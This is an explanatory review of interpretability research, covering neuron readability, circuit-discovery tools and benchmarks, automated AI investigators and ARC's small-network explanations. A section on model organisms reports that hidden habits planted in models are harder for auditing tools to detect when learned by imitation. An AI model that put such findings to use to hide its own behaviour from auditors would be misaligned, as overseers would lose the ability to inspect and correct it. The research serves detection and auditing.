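The induction head is a clearer example of a mechanism that recurs. It is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Jones" appears early in a text and "Mary" comes up again, the head makes "Jones" more likely. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates the circuit in a two-layer transformer. A head in the first layer records at each word's position which word came before it, so the position of "Jones" holds a record of "Mary". When "Mary" comes up again, the induction head, in the second layer, finds the position with the matching record and copies the word there, "Jones".

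Anthropic researchers, including Olsson, reported in 2022 that induction heads form in models of many sizes. They had strong causal evidence for what the heads do in small models without MLP layers, but mostly correlational evidence in larger ones. GPT-2 small also has induction heads, which are one of the seven kinds of head in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

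Induction heads probably appear in so many networks because almost any text repeats itself, and a transformer can exploit that repetition with only two layers of attention. An agent's more specialised abilities may have no equally obvious solution that every network would learn.

### A car among the dogs

Small and early networks can also teach researchers the wrong lesson. According to Cammarata, this happened with superposition.

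In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network had too few neurons and had stored the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so the car feature wasn't stored there. He says it was the only circuit of this kind they showed, and he knows of no other published example.

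He has also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, his explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Cammarata used vision models to test more directly whether networks overlap features when they run out of neurons. If they do, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader categories instead. For example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. He reports that the networks were legible at every size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a small model and work up. However, these are all image classifiers, and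 whether a neuron counts as legible is partly his own judgement.

He thinks most neurons that still seem to respond to unrelated things developed through what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Watching the neuron during training is a sensible way to check this kind of explanation, because a determined observer can otherwise find a connection between almost any two things.

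His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

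The models and tools have improved since then, but the new figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata treats these responses as extensions of the same job. He warns that the percentage changes with such choices and that readers shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could exist elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. For example, each feature might have its own direction at right angles to the rest, without any of those directions lining up with a neuron. The neurons would then look mixed even though no features overlapped. Conversely, readable neurons don't rule out overlapping features in the residual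 stream, where Linsefors still expects to find something like them.

### Measuring the neurons of a language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the essay, reports measurements from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. The team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into blocks called experts. A component called a router sends each token to only a few of these experts.

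The researchers first silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on every pass, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections by kind of use. Most neurons had a single kind of use, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron and tested it. Given only the description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activity simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.

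The 95% came from distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from similar passages that don't activate it. The 73% applies to strong activations, which affect the model most and are also the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap also came to a favourable view by looking at how neurons affect the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely in references to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the texts that activate the neuron would see hacking and the Bible, and an automatic description based on those texts alone didn't mention John.

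In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. A neuron's output also meant roughly the same thing in most layers. Many neurons usually shared in recalling a fact, but they tended to represent concepts related to it.

In their second part, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Without any training, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

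### What the critics dispute

Goodfire measured how few neurons matter in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to determine how many neurons each model must keep on a token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up in all four families of dense models.

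| Family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Someone explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma model may therefore have to consider about 20 times as many neurons as for the smallest, even if every neuron is perfectly readable. Many of these neurons probably matter little for any particular question, but the increase is still evidence against the hope that sparsity would keep explanations the same size as models grow.

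inneratom-ai also suspects that mixture-of-experts models flatter the neurons. A router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so its neurons see less variety and look more specialised. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as specialised as the router did. inneratom-ai has not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The post doesn't test the 90% figure either, which its authors plan to do next.

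Another objection concerns the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that safety researchers need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and wants the neurons tested on nonsense, on attempts to make a model misbehave, and on patterns it has to learn from the prompt. This is a particular problem for agents, which regularly process tool outputs and long histories unlike ordinary text.

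Better-known researchers have also been unenthusiastic about the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Nanda also thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

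Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that somebody can label. Hilton, as an ARC researcher, would want to know how the neurons together produce the model's behaviour, and Cammarata agrees that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. If Nikankin and colleagues are right about arithmetic, a researcher could label every neuron involved and still have to add up all their contributions to find out which sums the model will get wrong. The card-shuffling networks raise a similar concern on a much smaller scale, since all 100 fitted an account that could not guarantee a single correct answer.

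## Do automatic tools that recover known algorithms work on ordinary trained networks?

Researchers test automatic tools by running them on networks built with a known algorithm and counting their mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked the ablation evidence on card shuffling in a similar way, using a case where they already knew the answer.

If a tool fails on a network built to implement a known algorithm, it has missed something that was definitely there. Success is harder to interpret, because such a network may be tidier than an ordinary one, and the tool may depend on that tidiness. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried to make their test networks more like ordinary ones while still knowing which algorithm each one implemented.

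### Writing the answer into the weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One of them works out, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
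frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the last averages the marks over the selected positions. For the text "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. An operation that treats every position separately becomes an MLP layer, here a lookup table that gives 1 for x and 0 for anything else. An operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head, here one that attends equally to every position so far. Tracr then assigns these parts to layers, gives each variable its own channels in the residual stream and writes out the weights. Of this model's 14 channels, twelve hold the input,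 one holds the marks and one holds the answer, so anyone who has the program can label them all.

A tool could do well on such a model just by reading the channels one at a time, which wouldn't work if features overlapped. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them into fewer channels. The model above still worked with six. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's. The original had a separate channel for each place a number could move to, whereas the compressed version seemed to record the place as a single quantity. The compressed model was more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked.

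### Searching for a circuit one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slow part of finding a circuit like the one for Mary and John, which is working out which connections matter. Their algorithm is called ACDC. One of their examples is how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where any number above 17 makes sense. For comparison, they used altered prompts in which the first year ends in 01, so that almost any ending would do. ACDC works like this:

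1. Draw the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes.
2. Run the model on the altered prompts and record what every connection carries.
3. Start at the output. Take one connection leading into it, and replace what it carries with the recording.
4. Measure how far the model's predictions are now from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
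5. Repeat for every connection into that node, then move back through the remaining nodes to the input.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and earlier deletions have left the predictions at a distance of 0.030 from the original ones. If deleting another connection raises the distance to 0.034, the connection stays deleted. If the distance rises to 0.060, ACDC restores the connection. In GPT-2 small, the search kept 68 of about 32,000 connections for the task about years, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

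ACDC did badly on two models compiled with Tracr when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered inputs. When they used zeros instead, it found both circuits perfectly at any threshold. For ordinary models they preferred altered inputs, since zeros can put a network into a state it would never normally reach. So a researcher who chose the settings on compiled models would have chosen the wrong ones for GPT-2.

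The results on GPT-2 have a different weakness. The tests compared ACDC's output with circuits that people had found, and Conmy and colleagues expected these circuits to include some unnecessary connections and lack some important ones. ACDC also tended to miss the heads that make the right answer less likely, because deleting them improves the model's performance.

They also ran their tools on reset networks, which could no longer continue repeated patterns. A good tool should find no circuit for that ability in these networks. Two older methods that they compared with ACDC partly succeeded in finding one, which suggests that these methods can report circuits that don't exist, as OpenAI's pruning method did in Drori's tests.

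### Training a network around a known circuit

Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and none of its features overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more natural weights by training 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. Eighty-five of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

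During training, each variable in the program was assigned to a part of the network, and values were swapped in both. For example, one program tracks the fraction of x's so far by marking each x with 1 and every other letter with 0. If its input is "x a c x" but its marks are replaced with those for "x x c a", which are 1, 1, 0, 0, its answers become 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2. The same swap in the network gives the assigned part the activations it would have for "x x c a". Training penalises the network if its answers then differ from the program's.

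An earlier version of this method stopped there, so parts of the network that weren't assigned to anything could help compute the answer without affecting the penalty. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping activations in the unassigned parts and penalising any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data.

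The final weights look much more like those of ordinary small transformers than Tracr's do, and ACDC's results on them are closer to its results on ordinary transformers. Replacing a spare part's activity with its average correctly leaves the answer unchanged, but replacing it with zeros sometimes changes the answer. Using zeros would therefore be misleading here, although it worked perfectly on compiled models.

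ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns an on-off switch for every part of the network at once. Conmy and colleagues had only a few tasks and couldn't tell which of the two methods was better. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection instead of testing each one. An improved version that averages the gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

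These rankings may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and suspected that this hurt the methods that rely on gradients. They also argue that a tool that fails on their networks can't be trusted on the largest language models. That seems reasonable for most failures, but a tool that failed because of unusually small gradients might do better on an ordinary network.

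### What happened on ordinary models

The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how the tools perform on models that nobody built for a test. It compared the tools on GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion weights, using Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple questions about colours, and school science questions. GPT-2 small, which researchers have often used to study circuits, got 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but no more than 10% on any other task.

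No one knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The score is how strongly the model prefers the right answer for the original prompt to the right answer for an altered prompt. Everything outside the circuit gets its activity from the altered prompt. If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit −5 and the circuit 3, then the circuit recovers 8 of the 10 points between the empty circuit and the full model, and its faithfulness is 0.8. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a tool couldn't benefit from a lucky choice of size.

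They turned these measurements into a performance score, which rewards high faithfulness, and a distance score, which penalises any departure from 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads pushing against the right answer might reach a faithfulness of 1.2. It would do well on the performance score because it does the task better than the full model, but poorly on the distance score because it no longer behaves like the full model. Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance score for explaining a model's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Safety researchers would usually want this score too.

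Attribution methods and methods that learn on-off switches were best at finding circuits, though most methods of these kinds had trailed ACDC on InterpBench. This suggests that researchers shouldn't choose a tool for a language model by its rank on small networks with known circuits. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two benchmarks used different versions of the methods and different scores.

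The benchmark also tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. If the tool has found the right place, swapping the variable's value there should change the model's answer in a predictable way. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which direction in the activations to swap. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw activations. However, distributed alignment search works only if researchers can name the variable in advance, and they might not know which variables to name for an agent that writes software. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve that problem by finding features without needing the variables to be named first.

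### Plausible features from random networks

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did better than classifiers built from the autoencoders' features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

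Another 2025 result casts doubt on the usual evidence that a sparse autoencoder has worked, namely that people or language models can say what its features respond to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. By standard automatic measures, the features were about as easy to describe as those from trained transformers.

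Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it, and a random network preserves some of that structure. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" may therefore show only that the network's activations still contain information about its input. It doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it. A random network is an easy control for this, much as Conmy and colleagues' reset networks were for circuits.

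### Reading programs out of trained transformers

More encouraging evidence comes from reversing what Tracr does. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (one to four layers, 16 to 256 channels) in the ordinary way and then automatically extracted programs from them.

They first rewrite the transformer as a program. This is exact if they can replace layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, with a simpler linear operation. The resulting program is too long to read. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a text, it has 16,201,616 lines. They then use learned switches to remove every line that makes little difference, and replace tables of weights with named operations such as "find the matching token". This shortens the four-layer network's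 program to three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the text and pick the largest. They count a program as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it agrees with the network at every position where the network has to make a prediction.

The program for copying a list without repeated items is an induction head. Another program checks brackets that can nest up to four deep. Like OpenAI's bracket circuit, it averages over the text, but it compares the average excess of opening brackets over closing ones with a start marker's share of the tokens. At a depth of four in a text of 50 tokens, the excess is 4/50 and the marker's share is 1/50. In 100 tokens both are half as large, so the excess is still four times the marker's share. OpenAI's circuit compares its average with a fixed cut-off, so it makes mistakes on long lists.

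The method's success depended mostly on whether the network worked on inputs longer than those it had trained on. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens and test inputs up to 150. Huang and colleagues could train networks that passed on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, and they recovered programs for all eight, which included sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. They failed on copying with repeated items, binary addition and parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s), where no network they trained handled the longer inputs.

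They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks handled longer inputs for 14 of these, but the method recovered programs for only nine. For one of the other five, the network perfectly recognised strings without three zeros in a row, but it depended on layer normalisation in a way that a linear operation couldn't reproduce.

Six other networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer ones. When Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched only the shorter inputs, the chances of finding one improved for three networks, but the method still failed on the other three. A network can therefore be reliable on familiar inputs without having a simple program that this method can find. This could be common in language models if Nikankin and colleagues are right that these models do arithmetic with a bag of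 heuristics.

Comparing networks by their programs can also reveal similarities that are missed when comparing their circuits. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent letter, starting each from different random weights. Pruning left seven different graphs, but all ten networks gave the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step. Sheng and Fu's finding that circuits in different transformers overlap very little might therefore be less discouraging if the transformers are compared by their programs.

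Huang and colleagues haven't tried their method on language models. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has to handle grammar, facts and much else. But they think a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and their best evidence for this is induction heads.

### Hidden habits and how they got there

For larger models, researchers often settle for knowing a behaviour instead of the whole algorithm. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then test whether a tool can find it. These models are called model organisms, after the animals biologists study in place of people.

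Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether it matters how a model acquires its habit. They used two base models of about a billion weights and three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They trained 61 models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

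Most of the methods trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents that mentioned the habit indirectly, or pairs of answers marked as better and worse. The most realistic method repeated a stage of the base model's original training with some of the data changed to encourage the habit.

The researchers then tried to discover the habits with four tools, including the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. The most realistic training often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Otherwise, which training methods made models easier to interpret depended on the habit, the tool and the base model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of their main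 results.

Habits were even harder to find in 96 models that acquired them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The rate was only 5.6% when the imitated model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that specialised training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools detect. A model that learns from another's ordinary answers wouldn't pick up those traces.

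Just mixing in unrelated training data didn't reliably make a test realistic. In eight comparisons on one base model, it lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice, and made little difference in the other four.

The tools also did best when the researchers could compare the altered model with the original, but someone auditing a new frontier model often has no suitable original. The models tested were small and had harmless habits, so the results may not carry over exactly to deception in a large agent. Still, the results make any success on a single model organism less convincing, including the Jacobian lens showing "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

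### AI systems as investigators

Somebody still has to work out what the results of all these tools mean. A circuit from ACDC, for example, is a list of connections that doesn't explain what they do. Researchers increasingly give this work to AI systems, and they can also test those systems on problems with known answers.

FIND, a benchmark from 2023, consists of functions with known descriptions. An AI system chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and describes the function. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models often described a function's overall behaviour correctly but missed local details. A system might discover that a function doubles its input, but not that it behaves differently for inputs between 40 and 45. Unlike InterpBench, FIND can test explanations in plain language. However, Gupta and colleagues note that InterpBench's networks are about as simple as FIND's functions.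 A system that misses details in functions this simple will probably miss some in a language model too, and an agent's most dangerous behaviour may be one of those details.

Newer systems run more experiments before choosing a description. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that explains the features of a sparse autoencoder. It looks at texts that activate the feature strongly or weakly, forms a hypothesis, and writes new examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature. It also steers the model with the feature to see what changes, then scores its explanation and revises it. This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would cost between about $180,000 and $780,000.

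*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to describe neurons that respond to unrelated things. The agents separate each neuron's meanings and revise their descriptions using its real activations. On three open models, the activations predicted from these descriptions correlated more strongly with the real ones than those predicted from descriptions written in a single attempt.

That score covers only what activates a neuron. A description can get this right and still miss the neuron's effect on the model's output, as Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron showed. Steering the neuron and replacing its activity with activity simulated from the description both test that effect directly.

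Tigges and colleagues, who ran such simulations, added a test that a vague description is unlikely to pass. They had an AI system use the descriptions to write new text that should activate the neurons, and some of it activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but a description could pass and still omit a rarer kind of text that matters for safety.

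Describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how they work together. Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace automatically which neurons in a language model led to an output, which gives an investigator a circuit to describe. But someone then has to judge whether the description is complete. ARC would measure how accurately an explanation estimates the network's behaviour. Another test is whether someone can rebuild the network from the description.

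Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried the rebuilding test on small transformers in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write code that set every weight, without training the transformers. The resulting transformers got every test question right on 13 algorithmic tasks, usually by following a textbook algorithm. For example, one finds the largest number that divides both A and B by repeatedly replacing the pair with their difference and the smaller number. Starting from 12 and 8, it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, and finally 4 and 0, so the answer is 4.

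Opus then described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of Opus built a new network from only the task and the description. All the rebuilt networks were perfectly accurate on the algorithmic tasks, but this alone shows little, because a capable AI system might solve such tasks without a description. The sizes are better evidence, because networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, while those built without one had about 2,000 times as many.

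The researchers also tried four language tasks that have no exact algorithm, such as telling whether a film review is positive. On these tasks, the rebuilt networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description. The originals were still fairly simple, and Opus had instructions to keep them understandable. Ordinary training doesn't push a language model to be understandable, so a 200-word description of one of its circuits would probably leave out much more.

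## How fast does the cost of a full explanation grow?

Opus could rebuild a small transformer from a 200-word description, but ARC wants an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy at least as good as one from sampling. ARC can try this at several sizes with AlgZoo, a collection of four families of networks, one for each task. It has spent longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and has analysed three of those networks in detail.

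| | 10 weights | 32 weights | 432 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers in the list | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Far cheaper | About equal | None good enough |

Three networks are too few to fit a growth curve, but they show which methods stop working and when.

### Ten weights and six regions

The smallest network has the same layout as the hand-set pair of neurons, A and B. After a rescaling that leaves its answers unchanged, the trained network updates like this when a number x arrives:

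new A = ReLU(−pA + qB + x)

new B = ReLU(rA − sB − x)

In the hand-set version, p, q, r and s are all 1. In the trained version, p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. At the end, the network picks the first position if αA is greater than βB, where α and β are positive.

Suppose the first number is 1, so that A is 1 and B is 0. When the second number x arrives, A becomes ReLU(x − p) and B becomes ReLU(r − x). There are three cases:

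1. If x is less than p, only B is above zero, and the network picks the second position. This is correct, because x is less than 1.
2. If x is greater than r, only A is above zero, and the network picks the first position. This is also correct, because x is greater than 1.
3. If x is between p and r, both neurons are above zero, and the network switches from one answer to the other at x = (αp + βr) ÷ (α + β).

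Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number doesn't change the answer, so these cases cover every positive first input. A negative first input gives three more cases. On a graph with one input on each axis, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the scores are weighted sums of the inputs.

The network is always right in four of the wedges. In the other two, its accuracy depends on how close the switch is to the point where the two numbers are equal. Training put both switching points within about 1 part in 2,048 of the right place, so the network can be wrong only when the numbers differ by less than about 0.05%.

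On the graph, the mistakes lie in two slivers between the line of equal inputs and the lines where the network switches. Each sliver has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Inputs drawn from a bell curve are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so:

error rate ≈ (2 × 1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate. ARC needed only a few arithmetic operations to compute the estimate, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to be as accurate.

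ARC then counted the surprise in its explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether p, q, r and s are each above or below 1
- 4 bits for which input counts for more in each of the four easy wedges
- 22 bits for the two switching points, at 11 bits each, because 2¹¹ is 2,048

The calculation was almost exact, so hardly any surprise remained, and the total was about 40 bits. Training plausibly needed about that many bits of optimisation, since the switching points would be very unlikely to land so close by luck. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying it fully understands this network.

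The explanation is still a case-by-case check, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a network with 16 neurons that reads ten numbers one at a time, a neuron is either on or off 160 times. Most of the 2¹⁶⁰ combinations never occur, but checking each one that does could easily take more bits than the network contains. If each of its 432 weights takes 32 bits, the network contains 13,824 bits, so training can't have put in more than 13,824 bits of optimisation.

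### Thirty-two weights, then 432

Checking every case already took too much computation for the 32-weight network. ARC's researchers looked for approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several cases, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that used different amounts of computation. To test whether the estimates were close only by luck, they added noise to the weights and compared their estimates with the true accuracy of many noisy versions. The method did about as well as sampling. The researchers think they more or less understand the network, but are less sure of this than for the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to hand-set the weights of an improved version, which is right 99.99% of the time.

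They took a different approach to the 432-weight network, looking for features first. Neurons 2 and 4 are the pair that holds the running maximum, and three more neurons build on them:

- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number.
- Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum.
- Neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest number instead.

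Suppose the list so far is 4, 9, 6, 5. Neurons 7 and 6 both hold 9 − 5 = 4. Neuron 1 ignores the 9, so it holds 6 − 5 = 1. The difference between neurons 7 and 1 is 3, which shows that the third-latest number is the largest and exceeds the next largest by 3.

The researchers extended this idea to a hand-set network that calculates the maximum ten times, leaving out a different position each time. This network gets 99% of lists right, but it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC hasn't decoded have many strong connections, and nobody has matched them to neurons in the hand-set network. Even the descriptions of the five decoded neurons are approximate, because they treat small weights as zero.

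The trained network also makes almost five times as many mistakes as the hand-set one. An estimate of its accuracy has to account for those mistakes, some of which may come from the small weights that the descriptions leave out. Knowing what five neurons do is therefore far from enough to calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy.

Sampling is hard to match here because it takes so little computation. Running the network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand random lists take about 2.9 million, which is trivial for a modern computer, and typically give the network's accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC says that a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be "a major research breakthrough" for this network.

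Several readers of ARC's post tried to explain more of the network's behavior. One found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 mostly depends on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set every number in the list to zero except the largest two, and the network then got every answer right. This suggests that the other eight numbers, which shouldn't affect the answer, cause its mistakes. The same reader found that the network's activity follows a spiral as the list goes on, and that the position along the spiral shows how long ago a number appeared. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy.

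Someone asked this reader to use the account to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader made some progress by recording which neurons are on at each step after a large number arrives. Once that pattern is known, the rest of the calculation is linear. But this analysis also covers only lists with two nonzero numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on those. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks at the end of August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described the goal of matching sampling as "surprisingly difficult".

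Researchers have partially explained much larger networks, tracing parts of a circuit in a language model with 70 billion weights. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should first be able to understand AlgZoo's small networks, because language models can easily do the same tasks. But tiny networks may be unusually hard to explain for their size. A network with 16 neurons has to use almost all of them for everything it does, whereas a larger network has room to keep its calculations separate, so the effort of explaining each weight might fall as networks grow.

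### Passing a distribution through a random network

ARC's plan for larger networks starts with networks that haven't been trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain stacks of layers with random weights. They used the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, without running the network on any of them.

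Their method follows the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how much neurons vary and how far they vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness. A bell curve has no cumulants beyond the second order, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method has four steps:

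1. Start with the inputs, whose averages are zero and whose variances are one.
2. Multiply by the first layer's weights. Simple rules give the new cumulants exactly. For instance, the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.
3. Apply ReLU. This step is approximate, because it replaces ReLU with a series of polynomials and keeps only the first few terms.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the average output.

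For example, suppose two neurons each receive a separate bell-curve input. After ReLU, each has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds 0.5 times the first and subtracts 0.2 times the second, so its sum has an average of 0.12 and a variance of 0.099. If this sum followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be 0.194. The true average is lower, at 0.167, because the sum's distribution is lopsided. Correcting for this with the third-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.185. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve and the corrections are smaller.

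Each additional order improves the estimate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, 65,536 variances and covariances, and 16.8 million third-order cumulants. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found a compressed way to store the higher orders that gives the same answers with less computation. They also had to treat a neuron's own variance more carefully than its covariance with other neurons, which is usually much smaller. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

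Let n be the number of neurons in a layer and ε the error that the user will accept. For a fixed number of layers, the computing time grows like this:

sampling: n²/ε²

cumulants: n/ε²

One run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Ignoring constants, the cumulant method is n times faster than sampling. The proof of this speedup applies to networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, when the required error is at most about 1/n. Experiments with ReLU agreed with the theory.

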